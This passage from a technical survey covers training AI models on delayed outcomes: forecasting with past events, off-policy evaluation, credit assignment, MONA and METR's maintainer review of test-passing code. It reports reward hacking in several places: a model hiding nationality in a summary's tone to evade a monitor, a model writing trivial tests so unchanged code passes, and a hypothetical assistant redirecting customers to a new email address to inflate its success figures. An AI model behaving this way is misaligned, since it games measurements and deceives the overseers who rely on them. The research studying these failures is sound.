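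An extended version of the work, by Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues (2025), also called *Impatient Bandits*, adds a two-month randomised test in a system with hundreds of millions of users. The comparison group's algorithm also aimed for two-month listening, but it could learn only from discoveries at least 60 days old, so it gave new shows a standard value. The table shows the change when the algorithm used partial records as well, per recommendation that appeared on a user's screen:

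| | Recently released shows | All shows |
|---|---|---|
| Users who started listening | up nearly 30% | down slightly |
| Active days over 60 days | up more than 50% | up 7% |
| Minutes over 60 days | up more than 50% | up more than 10% |

Spotify later introduced the method for all users. The live system ranked shows by their expected results and did not deliberately explore, so the test is evidence for the belief updating but not for the Thompson sampling.

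Most of the benefit depends on the older shows. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the learned relationships with an uninformative starting point in a simulation, the method did no better than waiting. The support company could also use past versions to learn how returns in the first week relate to returns over 30 days, but its estimate would be misleading for a new version whose fixes fail in the third week. Spotify's early signals were also part of the outcome. McDonald and colleagues point out that when early signals aren't part of the outcome, the method needs the same assumptions as the surrogate index.

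### Training on events that are already over

Developers can avoid the wait by asking the model to predict past events without showing it the outcomes. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) did this with 10,000 questions from Polymarket, a market where people bet on events. For each question, they picked a random date before the question closed and gave the model news headlines from before that date. The model stated a probability, and its reward was the negative of the Brier score. In a second experiment, they added about 100,000 automatically generated questions.

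They tested the result on 1,265 later questions. Calibration error here is the average gap, without squaring, and lower is better on both measures.

| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Original model (14 billion parameters) | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| Trained model, combining seven forecasts | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Polymarket prices | 0.151 | 0.043 |

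The trained model beat o1, a much larger model, but not the market.

Standard GRPO also produced too many extreme forecasts when outcomes were noisy. 39% of its forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, and many were exactly 0% or 100%. When the researchers stopped dividing rewards by the group's standard deviation, the share fell to 8%. This division can favor extreme forecasts over accurate ones. Suppose an event has a 90% chance and the model tries forecasts of 90% and 100%. The 100% forecast scores better by 0.01 if the event happens and worse by 0.19 if it doesn't, so the 90% forecast scores better on average. Dividing by the standard deviation makes both differences the same size, so the 100% forecast gets a higher average reward because it scores better nine times out of ten.

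Two studies from 2026 extended the approach. In one of them, *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained the open model Qwen3-32B on 5,120 events generated from news articles. On 293 human-written questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, the model's Brier score improved from 0.247 to 0.179 and its calibration error halved. A model seven times as large scored 0.211. A separate language model looked up what had happened without seeing the forecasts. As with the simulator in RLHS, the model being trained couldn't influence the separate model's mistakes, but consistent mistakes, such as recording poorly reported events as not having happened, would still affect the reward.

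*Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026) let the model search for its own evidence during training. After 2,113 questions, its calibration error had fallen from 0.185 to 0.128, and its searches per question from 3.8 to 2.25. On 265 new questions it scored 0.254, where lower is better, against 0.256 for Claude Opus 4.5, an older Anthropic model. Both did slightly worse than answering 50% to every question, which would have scored 0.25. Market prices scored 0.189, even though the researchers had excluded questions on which the market was nearly certain. The training mainly taught the model to be less overconfident and to finish its answers.

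Past events work well for training forecasting models because a forecast doesn't change the event. One election result can therefore be used to score any number of forecasts. A customer support reply, however, can change what happens next, so the outcome of an old reply can't be used directly to score a new one. It can still help train a model that predicts outcomes.

### How the answer leaks into the past

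Training on past events works only if the model has no access to their outcomes. If some training cases contain the answer, the model earns high rewards for finding it, a skill that is useless when the event is still in the future. A test with the same leak will make the model look better than it is.

The model may already contain the answer, because developers trained it on text written after the event. Telling it to ignore later facts doesn't solve this. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) warns that a model can avoid mentioning those facts while its forecasts still benefit from them. It is safer to use only events that ended after the model's training data cutoff, as both 2026 studies did.

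Search results can also leak answers. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) tested three models on 827 questions whose answers they could not have known. It measured leakage of at most 0.6% without search and between 16.7% and 18.5% with search restricted by date, so the leaks must have come from the documents. Dates are unreliable because websites update old pages and mislabel new ones. *The Corroboration Illusion* (2026) found articles with stated dates from 1995 to 2029 in a collection of news from 2024 and 2025, and instead used the time a program downloaded each article. Afifi and colleagues combined a date filter with a list of blocked sites and a language model that checked every result.

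Even the choice of questions can reveal answers. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives the example "Will Sudan experience a civil war before 2036?" If a dataset from 2024 contains only questions with known answers, the answer to this one must be "yes", because "no" would not be certain until 2036. In their 2025 study, Turtel and colleagues therefore tested only on questions that were due to close before they built the dataset. They also trained the model on each question only once, in date order, because it would have memorized the answers by a second pass.

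*FutureWorld* (2026) removes most of these risks by training on a live stream of questions as their answers arrive. But developers have to wait for answers again, so this only works well for questions that resolve within days or weeks.

### Dividing one result among many steps

Once the outcome arrives, the training method still has to assign credit to individual steps. A support conversation may contain ten replies but have only one outcome label, such as "stayed solved". The simplest method, which GRPO uses, gives every reply the same credit, so a useless apology in a successful conversation gets as much as the reply that fixed the problem. These errors average out because the apology will also appear in failed conversations, but this can take a great many conversations.

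Intermediate ratings make this faster. Let V be the estimated chance of success at each point in the conversation, either from a rater or from a learned model called a critic. For a reply with no further ratings after it, a common formula for its credit is

credit = [V(after) − V(before)] + λ × [Y − V(after)]

This λ is a weight between 0 and 1, unrelated to the rate in Chapelle's model. The training signal depends only on the rating at λ = 0 and on the outcome at λ = 1, where the rating after the reply cancels out, much as it does in potential-based shaping.

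Suppose the chance of success is 60% and an apology doesn't change it, but raters consistently think that it adds 5 percentage points. Single ratings also vary around this by 10 points. The table shows the typical error in the apology's estimated effect, in percentage points:

| Conversations | Outcome only (λ = 1) | Half weight (λ = 0.5) | Rating only (λ = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15.5 | 8.3 | 5.9 |
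| 100 | 4.9 | 3.5 | 5.1 |
| 10,000 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 5.0 |

Ratings work better than outcomes when outcomes are scarce, but the error in ratings never falls below 5 points. A company should therefore move λ towards 1 as it collects more outcomes.

### Working backwards from the result

Hindsight credit assignment takes a different approach. It asks how much more often the policy had taken a certain step in cases that ended well than it does in general. Suppose the assistant asks for an error log in 50% of comparable conversations, but in 60% of those that stay solved. The overall success rate is 66%, so Bayes' rule gives the success rate after asking:

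66% × (60% / 50%) = 79%

If the assistant does not ask for logs, the figure is 66% × (40% / 50%) = 53%. If a step makes no difference, the two shares are equal, so the ratio is 1 and the step gets no extra credit. The ratio is valid only if the conversations are comparable. If the assistant asks for logs mostly when the problem is easy, the step gets credit for successes that are due to the easy problems.

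*Improving Reward-Based Hindsight Credit Assignment* (Ramesh, He and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a simulated 50-step task where only the first choice matters. That choice earns or loses 0.02 at the end. Until then, the agent receives random rewards whose total has a standard deviation of about 0.7, or 35 times as much. The paper's method learned the right choice faster than standard methods based on a critic. It also beat an earlier hindsight method that applied the ratio only to later rewards and so let in noise from the immediate ones.

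In a second task, an agent had to move a paddle to catch a falling object, and the researchers varied both the noise and how early the paddle froze. With strong noise and an early freeze, the hindsight method did well and the critic-based method almost completely failed. With weak noise, the critic-based method was best at nearly every delay. The critic-based method was also far better at landing a simulated spacecraft, where useful feedback comes soon after each action. Hindsight is therefore worth its extra complexity mainly when the delay is long and the rewards in between are noisy.

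The ratio requires a model that estimates how likely each step was, given the result, and this model has to be retrained whenever the policy changes. The estimate is harder for language models because the possible replies are practically unlimited. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) applies the idea to language models. According to *GraphHCA* (2026), that paper's method has the language model reassess its own steps in an extra pass that includes the outcome. These assessments are still a model's judgments, so they can share the errors of other ratings. For example, a model that tends to rate apologies as helpful may credit the apology whenever a conversation went well.

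## Can outcomes logged under an old policy evaluate a new one?

Off-policy evaluation estimates how well a new policy would perform from outcomes recorded under an old one, so a 30-day record can still be useful after the company replaces the policy that produced it. The method works well when both policies choose between a few options, but poorly when they write long text.

### Three estimators

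For each case, the log contains the context X, the old policy's action A and the outcome Y. Suppose the support assistant has only two actions, answering directly and escalating to a human. The old policy, π₀, answers 80% of conversations directly, and 50% of those problems stay solved. It escalates the other 20%, of which 70% stay solved, so its overall success rate is 54%. The new policy, π₁, would escalate 60%. For simplicity, both policies escalate at random, whatever the problem.

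Importance weighting counts each logged outcome in proportion to how much more often the new policy would take that action:

w = π₁(A | X) / π₀(A | X)

estimate = average of w × Y

A direct answer gets a weight of 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5, and an escalation gets 0.6 / 0.2 = 3. The estimate is 0.8 × 0.5 × 50% + 0.2 × 3 × 70% = 62%.

The method needs the correct probabilities for both policies. X must also include everything that affected both the choice of action and the outcome. This condition fails if staff escalated confused customers and the log doesn't show who was confused. The old policy must also have sometimes taken every action that the new one might take in the same context. *Prompt Optimization with Logged Bandit Data* (Kiyohara, Cao and colleagues, 2025) calls this condition action support. If the old version never issued refunds, reweighting its logged outcomes can't estimate what refunds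 would do.

The direct method uses the log to fit a model q̂(X, A) that predicts the outcome of each action, then averages its predictions over the actions the new policy would take:

estimate = average of q̂(X, π₁)

Estimating the new policy's success rate from a model's predictions doesn't require the old policy's probabilities, but the predictions must be accurate for the new policy's actions, including those rare in the log. If the model predicts a 60% success rate after escalation when the true rate is 70%, the estimate is 0.4 × 50% + 0.6 × 60% = 56% instead of 62%.

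The doubly robust estimator starts from the direct method and adds the weighted prediction errors:

estimate = average of [q̂(X, π₁) + w × (Y − q̂(X, A))]

In the example, the correction adds 0.2 × 3 × 10 = 6 points, which brings the estimate from 56% back to 62%. The doubly robust estimator is right on average if either the weights or the predictions are right. Suppose the company wrongly believes that the old policy escalated 30% of conversations. Importance weighting alone would then give 51%, but the doubly robust estimate would still be 62% if the predictions were accurate, because their errors would average zero whatever the weights. With both the wrong escalation rate and the inaccurate predictions that gave 56%, the doubly robust estimate would be 60%.

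### How much of the log is left

Unequal weights make an estimate noisier, since a few heavily weighted cases can dominate it. The usual measure is the effective sample size:

effective sample size = (sum of w)² / (sum of w²)

In the example, the average weight is 1 and the average squared weight is 0.8 × 0.5² + 0.2 × 3² = 2, so 2,000 logged outcomes have an effective sample size of 1,000. This means they are roughly as informative as 1,000 outcomes collected under the new policy. The comparison is approximate because the noise also depends on the estimator. For the 2,000 logged outcomes, the margin of error is 4.3 points with importance weighting and 2.9 with the doubly robust estimator, compared with 2.1 for 2,000 outcomes collected under the new policy.

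A smaller change to the policy leaves a larger effective sample. If the new policy escalated 25% of conversations, the effective sample would be 98% of the log. If it escalated all of them, only the 20% that the old policy had escalated would count.

### Why long text defeats weighting

When the assistant writes a reply, the action is the entire text. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the probability of a reply is the product of its tokens' probabilities. The weight is therefore also a product, with one ratio for each token.

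Suppose two versions of the assistant are so similar that the squared ratio averages 1.01 per token, independently of the other tokens. Over 500 tokens, the average squared weight is 1.01⁵⁰⁰, or about 145, so the effective sample is about 1/145 the size of the log. The company's 2,000 outcomes would give an effective sample of about 14. With replies of 1,000 tokens, even 100,000 outcomes would give an effective sample of only about 5.

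Differences can be much larger in practice. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) measured how much one round of written feedback changed the probabilities a model gave to its answers to competition math problems. The logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities with and without feedback averaged 0.13 per token but 142 per answer, a factor of more than 10⁶¹.

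Developers face the same problem when they train a model on answers from a slightly older version of it. Common remedies reduce the noise by accepting some bias. *Stable Asynchrony* (2026) describes capping or discarding extreme weights. Another remedy adjusts each weight for answer length, but *VESPO* (2026) shows that a short and a long answer can then get the same weight even though their true weights differ. *FlashREINFORCE* (2026) weights each token separately. This corrects for the choice of the next token but not for the text before it, and the remaining error grows as the two versions differ more.

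Conversations add another difficulty, because the customer's second message depends on the assistant's first reply. *The Replay Gap* (Gonuguntla, 2026) measured this effect with AI agents that fix software bugs. Each agent worked on a task until a chosen point, where a different model took over. When the switch came 30% of the way through, the new model's first action differed from the logged one about three-quarters of the time, and only 3% to 8% of the remaining logged steps still applied. Some of this divergence was noise, since restarting the same model preserved 27% or 74% of the steps, depending on the model.

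Gonuguntla also tried to predict the results of switching from each model's logged attempts at the same tasks. The predictions missed all three successes and included two successes that never happened. Five cases are too few to measure how often such predictions are wrong, and nearly all attempts at the tasks failed. The evidence that the logged steps stop applying is much stronger. Gonuguntla accepts using logs to choose which model should answer a single question, since the question doesn't depend on the choice.

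### Healthy weights and near-chance rankings

Landesberg and Narayan expected importance weighting to work after making the weights less extreme. They treated the base policy's answers in their benchmark as the log and used them to estimate the quality of the other policies. They calculated the weights from each model's probability of writing the logged answers, and smoothed them mainly by making them rise or fall steadily with the cheap judge's score.

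| New policy | Effective sample before smoothing | Effective sample after smoothing | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clone of the base policy | 26% | 99% | 80% |
| Different instruction | 0.6% | 95% | 49% |
| Larger model | 0.7% | 82% | 19% |
| Deliberately unhelpful | 0.4% | 85% | 26% |

Smoothing made the effective sample size look adequate, but the rankings hardly improved. The method ordered 47% of pairs correctly, compared with the 50% expected by chance, even though the unhelpful policy should have been easy to rank.

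A large effective sample means only that the weights are nearly equal. If the company in the escalation example set both weights to 1, its effective sample would be 100%, but its estimate would be 54%, the old policy's success rate.

The last column of the table measures whether the old policy wrote the kind of answers that the new one tends to write. Landesberg and Narayan call this target-typicality coverage. It takes three steps:

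1. For each answer, calculate how surprising it is to the new policy, as the average negative logarithm of the probability per token.
2. Find the level of surprise that 90% of the new policy's own answers stay below.
3. Calculate the share of logged answers that stay below the same level.

An identical policy should score about 90%. Landesberg and Narayan recommend using logged data only if coverage is at least 70%, and only the clone passed. They also derive a lower limit on the standard error:

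standard error ≥ [noise / √n] × [α / √β] × mismatch

Here α is 0.9, β is the coverage, and the last factor measures how differently the two policies distribute their answers within the typical range. For the three policies that failed, Landesberg and Narayan report that the standard error was at least 24 to 61 times as large as it would otherwise be. With β between 19% and 49%, the coverage factor is only 1.3 to 2.1, so most of the increase must come from the last factor. Even when the old policy writes answers that look typical of the new one, it may write them in very different proportions.

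The weights were also unreliable. For the clone, every weight should have been 1 and the effective sample 100%, but the effective sample was 26% before smoothing, probably because of small numerical differences and inconsistencies in the service that calculated the probabilities. Landesberg and Narayan can't separate this problem from poor coverage. They also found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't let customers calculate these probabilities for their chat models, so many companies couldn't use the method.

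The calibrated ratings described earlier did much better, ordering 94.4% of pairs correctly. Each policy writes new answers for the cheap judge to score, so the method needs no weights and doesn't depend on what the old policy tended to write. A doubly robust estimator that also used the logged answers did no better, at 94.1%.

This comparison favours new answers because the "truth" was a GPT-5 score, which is available for any text. A support company can have a new version reply to old questions, but no customer receives those replies, so there are no 30-day outcomes to check the calibration against.

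### One score at the end of many steps

*Off-Policy Evaluation for Human Feedback*, by Gao, Gao and colleagues, develops a method for cases where people can't rate anything until a session is over. Ordinary importance weighting multiplies the final score by the ratios for all the steps. If each step had its own reward, that reward would be multiplied only by the ratios up to that step, so early rewards would have less extreme weights.

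Gao and colleagues therefore train a neural network to divide the final score among the steps. The parts must add up to the score, apart from discounting, and similar situations should receive similar amounts. Any standard estimator can then use these parts as if they were real rewards.

One of their two tests with people involved four patients with Parkinson's disease who had electrodes implanted in their brains. A policy adjusted the strength of the stimulation every two seconds in sessions of more than ten minutes. Its immediate reward penalised strong stimulation and a pattern of brain activity linked to the disease. In the final score, the patient's satisfaction rating counted for half, and hand speed and tremor for a quarter each. Six policies were tested on each patient, and the correlation between immediate reward and final score ranged from −0.28 to −0.60 across patients. Gao and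 colleagues attribute the minus sign to the rewards being penalties, but recording penalties as negative numbers would not by itself reverse a correlation. With only six policies per patient, the correlations are also very uncertain.

With all four standard estimators, the method estimated the final scores more accurately than two simpler ways of assigning them to steps. It made little difference to choosing the best policy, partly because clinicians had already excluded policies that seemed risky and some of the remaining ones performed similarly.

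The second test used records from 1,288 students on a university statistics course. For each of 12 problems, a tutoring program chose whether the student should work alone, get hints or see the solution. The final score was the improvement between two exams, an outcome rather than a rating. Getting the problems right during the session barely predicted this improvement, with correlations between 0.03 and 0.18.

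Gao and colleagues used four years of records to predict how four new policies would perform in the fifth. Importance weighting raised the rank correlation between predicted and actual results from at most 0.47 to 0.80 and reduced the average error from at least 0.70 to 0.57. But with weighting, choosing the policy with the highest estimate would have led to a slightly larger loss relative to the best policy (0.41 instead of 0.36). Only 140 students took part in the fifth year, about 35 per policy, so the actual ranking is also uncertain.

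### Weighting early signals instead of actions

Saito, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2024), in *Long-term Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning*, combine off-policy evaluation with the surrogate index. Importance weighting ignores early signals, while the surrogate index ignores the action. Their method splits the expected outcome into a part that depends on the early signals S and a part, h, that also depends on the action:

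estimate = average of [w(S, X) × (Y − ĥ(X, A, S)) + ĥ(X, π₁)]

The weight w(S, X) is now the ratio of how often each policy produces a given early signal. The two policies may choose actions with very different probabilities, but different actions can lead to similar ratings, so these weights vary less than ratios of action probabilities.

In the escalation example, suppose ratings and outcomes are related like this:

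| | Direct answer | Escalation |
|---|---|---|
| Rated solved | 75% | 90% |
| Stayed solved, if rated solved | 60% | 75% |
| Stayed solved, if rated unsolved | 20% | 25% |

Under the new policy, the share rated solved would rise from 78% to 84%. Conversations rated solved therefore get a weight of 0.84 / 0.78 = 1.08 and the others 0.16 / 0.22 = 0.73, which leaves an effective sample of 98% of the logged conversations instead of 50%. But these weights alone give an estimate of 57%, because escalation solves problems that don't show up in the ratings. If ĥ correctly adds 15 points for an escalation rated solved and 5 for one rated unsolved, the estimate returns to 62%.

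With correct weights, the method's estimate is right on average if surrogacy holds or if ĥ correctly predicts the differences in outcome between actions. In either case, ĥ doesn't have to predict the outcome itself accurately.

Saito and colleagues tested the method in a three-week experiment at Spotify with about four million users and three recommendation policies. They used older records and the first week's streams, clicks, likes and dislikes to predict streams in the third week. The method's squared error was 8% to 13% lower than the doubly robust estimator's and 10% to 16% lower than the surrogate index's. The improvement was consistent but modest, and three weeks is a short delay. Like the surrogate index, the method assumes comparability.

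A treatment that continues for months is harder to evaluate because later actions also affect the outcome. *Predicting Long Term Sequential Policy Value Using Softer Surrogates* (2024) combines a short trial of the new policy with long-term records from the old one. It assumes that once the early signals are known, later actions have no further effect on the long-term outcome.

### Adding simulated cases

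If the log contains too few relevant cases, developers can simulate more. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) trains a model on logged sessions to predict how the environment responds to each action. The new agent then acts in this simulation one step at a time. This avoids the long product of ratios, but an error in one simulated step can affect all later ones.

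Mandyam, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *PERRY*, correct such errors with real outcomes:

estimate = average simulated outcome under the new policy + average of [w × real outcome − simulated outcome from the same starting point]

This method has the same form as prediction-powered inference, with simulated cases in place of predictions. Unlike in that method, the real outcomes need weights because they come from the old policy. The 95% confidence intervals contained the true value in 96% to 98% of repeated runs on three simulators and a set of hospital records.

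Mixing simulated and real cases without the correction was much worse. On hospital records of potassium treatment, it gave an interval 0.008 wide that missed the true value of 0.746. The corrected interval contained the true value but was 1.19 wide, no narrower than the interval from importance weighting on the real records alone. Simulation helped more in a sepsis simulator, where the corrected interval was about 20% to 25% narrower. Mandyam and colleagues found that the method works best when the environment is unpredictable and the simulation is good, but a company with a good simulation has less need to correct it.

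### Where logged outcomes remain usable

Logged outcomes are most useful when the policy chooses from a short list. Landesberg and Narayan mention short outputs, choices between tools, and policies nearly identical to the old one. A support company could evaluate a new rule for when to escalate or which of two models should answer, even if it couldn't evaluate a new style of writing.

Developers can sometimes turn a writing problem into a choice of this type. Kiyohara and colleagues keep the language model fixed and treat the choice of instruction as the action. The log then needs the probability of each instruction, not of each reply. With many instructions, the weights become extreme again, so the researchers instead compare how often each policy produces sentences similar to the logged one. This helped most when there were many instructions, though treating similar sentences as interchangeable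 introduces some bias.

The company should also randomise on purpose and record the probabilities it used. *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) gives an example in which a program selects one of K candidate answers. It usually prefers those with high scores but makes a share ε of its choices completely at random:

probability of an answer = (1 − ε) × probability based on scores + ε / K

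With four candidates and ε = 10%, every answer has at least a 2.5% chance, so no weight can exceed 40.

Estimating these probabilities afterwards is risky. Mandyam and colleagues tested their method in a simulator where the old policy chose among 11 actions with equal probability (9.1% each). When they misstated ten of those probabilities by 2 percentage points, the share of intervals that contained the true value fell from 96% to 82%. Recording the probabilities takes almost no effort, but randomisation means that some customers get an answer the company thinks is worse. Randomisation is therefore best suited to choices where every option is acceptable.

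## Should a model be rewarded for outcomes at all?

Outcomes are hard to use because they arrive late, vary by chance and are often missing. Some researchers argue that developers shouldn't train on them even when they are prompt and complete, because a model may reach good results in ways that nobody would approve of. Others argue that ratings are more dangerous, because they limit a model to what people already recognise as good.

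### The case for outcomes

The reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton predict that AI systems will increasingly learn by acting in the world, and will draw their rewards from what happens around them and not from "human prejudgement" (*[Notes] Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025)). When a person scores plans before anyone has tried them, a better plan that looks wrong to the rater gets a low score, and training makes the model less likely to produce it. Silver and Sutton accept human reports about results, such as whether a cake tasted good, but they object to rewarding the recipe before anyone has baked it.

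The best-known example is Move 37, which DeepMind's program AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Top players took it for a blunder. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) points out that people understood how good the move was only after the game. AlphaGo had learned partly from winning and losing games against itself, so experts' low opinion of such moves didn't stop it from playing them.

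The rules of Go define winning exactly, so a program can't get a high reward without playing well. Few outcomes outside games have this property. *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* agrees with Silver and Sutton about where AI is heading, but strongly disputes their claim to know, at least in outline, how to make the resulting systems follow human commands or care about human welfare.

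### The case for judging the steps

The research organisation Ought (2022), which built AI tools for reasoning, argued that developers should supervise a model's process rather than its outcomes. The overseer judges whether each step is sensible, without waiting for the final result. People already trust some work on this basis. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and deployment plan, although nobody had launched a telescope like it before.

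Ought gave two reasons not to reward models for outcomes. For some tasks, such as predicting the effects of a vaccine over decades, outcomes arrive too late to train on. Also, as models become more capable, they will find more ways to raise a measured outcome without improving what it is supposed to measure, for example by tampering with sensors.

Suppose a company trains a model to give business advice. It could reward decisions that later made money, or decisions that looked good in advance to a supervisor with AI tools for checking them. Ought also describes a compromise, in which the model proposes only actions that look good in advance, and a predictor of long-term results chooses among those that look about equally good. This reverses the outcome gate described earlier, because approval comes first.

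Ought conceded that training on outcomes has usually worked better in machine learning. On any single measure, a system trained as a whole to raise that measure can almost always beat one built from separately supervised parts. The dispute, however, is about cases where the measured result and the real goal differ.

### How MONA works

Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind turned process supervision into a training method called myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval, or MONA. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action gets credit for its own reward and for every reward that follows. MONA replaces the later rewards with an overseer's approval:

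ordinary training: maximise reward now + expected later rewards

MONA: maximise reward now + approval

The approval is the overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be for the rest of the task, made without seeing what the action leads to. The model can still learn long plans, but only if the overseer can see why each step helps.

Suppose the support company counts a problem as solved if the customer doesn't write again within 30 days. In its first reply, the assistant can ask for an error log, or it can tell the customer to report any further problems from a different email address. The company's records won't link the new address to the old conversation, so 95% of problems will appear solved if the assistant suggests a new address, compared with 66% if it asks for a log. Ordinary training therefore favours suggesting the new address. With MONA, an overseer might give asking for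 the log an approval of 0.6 and suggesting the new address 0.1, and the assistant would learn to ask for the log. The overseer can give the new address a low approval without discovering the trick, as long as they see no reason why it would help.

MONA does not protect against a trick that works in a single step. An assistant that flatters the overseer will still earn approval, just as it earns high ratings in ordinary RLHF.

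### Hidden nationality in loan decisions

In one experiment, Farquhar and colleagues trained Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, to decide on invented loan applications. The model first wrote a summary that was supposed to leave out the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the application based only on that summary. A second copy of the model read each summary and penalised any reference to nationality.

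The researchers made the data unfair on purpose. The "correct" decision was to accept every Welsh applicant and reject every English one. It agreed with the applicant's finances, meaning whether income exceeded expenses, only 70% of the time. A correct decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so the best average reward without using nationality was

0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4

With ordinary training, the model's reward rose above 0.4 while the penalty for mentioning nationality stayed below 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1. The model had learned to describe the same finances more negatively for English applicants, and to use that wording when it made the decision. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, its reward fell sharply. The model trained with MONA got a reward of about 0.4, and changing the nationality didn't affect it. Both models received the same rewards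 for the same steps, but with MONA the reward for the decision didn't affect how the model learned to write summaries.

The penalty doesn't seem to have caused the concealment. In one run the researchers accidentally rewarded references to nationality instead of penalising them, and the model still hid it in the tone.

Farquhar and colleagues also tried to automate the approval. They gave each summary to a frozen copy of the model, had it make the loan decision, and used the resulting reward as approval. The bias came back because a negative tone also influenced the frozen copy's decisions. They warn that a prediction market could fail in the same way. Traders who noticed the hidden clue would correctly forecast a high reward, and the overseer would approve the summary without knowing why.

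Calibrated ratings could also have this weakness, since they too are forecasts of the recorded outcome. If replies that mention a new email address have good 30-day records, a calibration that uses the text of the reply will raise their scores. A company that wants MONA's protection would have to keep such corrections out of the approval. It could still use outcomes to compare finished versions of its assistant, although repeatedly choosing the winner would bring back some of the same pressure.

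### What MONA may give up

A model trained with MONA will usually earn less measured reward than one trained on all the later outcomes of its actions. It would be unlikely to learn Move 37, because an expert overseer would have disapproved of it. Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA would find the best policy if the approval were perfect, and that the model does at least as well as an expert if the approval correctly reflects how well that expert would do from each point on. The model can therefore surpass its overseer, but only through steps whose value the overseer can estimate.

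A model can do better work while earning less measured reward. In a second experiment, a model wrote tests for a programming problem, then wrote code that earned reward for passing those tests. On a list-sorting problem, the model with ordinary training wrote the same test ten times, using the numbers 1 to 5 already in order. Its code then returned the list unchanged. The model trained with MONA used a real sorting function. It earned less reward during training but did better on tests it hadn't written.

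These experiments show that the problem can occur, but not how often in practice. The language-model tasks had only two steps, and the researchers told the programming model to write bad code at first so that training had something to improve. In early 2025 they thought MONA was probably unnecessary for the systems of the time and recommended better monitoring first. They suggested MONA for cases where even rare disguised failures would be unacceptable.

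### When raters should see the consequences

MONA conflicts with RLHS, the method described earlier that shows raters simulated consequences before they judge. Farquhar and colleagues see RLHS as a remedy for flattery, which takes one step, but argue that showing raters consequences can encourage tricks that take several. They would rather keep consequences out of the reward and help raters resist flattery in other ways.

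Rating a response in hindsight is better than rating it beforehand when the result reveals a fact that the rater lacked and the model can't change how that result appears. For example, if an assistant tells a customer that a television has 8K resolution, the customer finds out whether it does after switching it on, and the assistant can't influence what they find.

Training on foresight is safer than training on outcomes when the model takes many steps, some of those steps can affect the measurement, and the overseer knows enough to judge them. For example, in the case of the new email address, the 30-day record would mislead a rater who saw it. If the model can affect the measurement and nobody can judge its steps, neither method is reliable. If failures are visible and easy to reverse, developers can train on outcomes and correct the tricks they find, which leaves the model a chance to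 discover something like Move 37.

### What maintainers think of code that passes its tests

Programming is a good setting for testing the dispute because projects have both automatic tests and experts who can read the code. METR's study used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real problems in open-source projects. Five AI models each tried to fix 95 problems in three projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest). Four active maintainers then reviewed 296 of the AI-written changes, including 31 that had failed the tests, and 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted. The maintainers were not told who had written each change.

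METR counted a change as successful only if it passed the tests and a maintainer would have merged it. To allow for inconsistent reviewers, METR divided each model's merge rate by 68%, the share of human-written changes that the maintainers accepted, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted would score 50%. After this correction, merge rates averaged 24.2 percentage points below the automated scores (standard error 2.7), compared with 34.9 points without it. These figures imply that the models solved just under 60% of the problems according to the tests, about 23% according to the maintainers, and about 33% after the correction.

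The correction is uncertain because it rests on only 47 human-written changes. The true acceptance rate for such changes could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 81%, which would put the gap between about 16 and 30 points. METR's margins of error don't include this uncertainty. The maintainers may also have recognised some of the human-written changes, which would make the 68% too high, but no reasonable correction for either problem removes the gap.

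For each rejection, the maintainers recorded the main reason:

- **Core functionality:** the change didn't fix the problem, or it had bugs.
- **Damage to other code:** the change fixed the problem but broke something else.
- **Code quality:** the code was wordy, for example, or ignored the project's standards.

The reasons attempts failed varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed far more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found that more of its passing changes didn't work properly. With Claude 4 Opus, many attempts that would previously have failed the tests passed them and fell short only on quality. Claude 4.5 Sonnet improved mainly on quality, where GPT-5 was weaker than the Anthropic models.

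Taste doesn't explain the whole gap. The maintainers also rated how close each change was to being ready, and when METR counted any change rated more than 80% ready as acceptable, the scores were still roughly half the automated ones. There is weaker evidence that merge rates improved 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, and this difference was no longer clear when METR included only models that led the field at their release.

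The tests rarely made the opposite mistake of rejecting a valid change. For 27 problems, maintainers reviewed changes that had failed the tests, and they found a valid change for only one. However, the study covers small tasks, with human-written changes averaging about 17 lines.

### Faulty tests and better grading

Tests in other benchmarks are less reliable. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports an audit of SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark with 731 public tasks. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks for closer review. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark), and experienced engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). Reviewers didn't examine the other 445 tasks as closely, so the true share could be higher.

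Some tests rejected correct code because it lacked details that the instructions never mentioned, such as a particular way of writing the solution. Others checked too little and accepted incomplete fixes. Some instructions left out requirements or pointed the model towards the wrong behaviour. OpenAI withdrew its earlier recommendation of the benchmark.

The best models' scores on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If at least 27.4% of the tasks are broken, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed broken tasks that make up at least 7.7% of the benchmark. Training a model on such tests would reward it for guessing what the tests check and punish some of its correct work.

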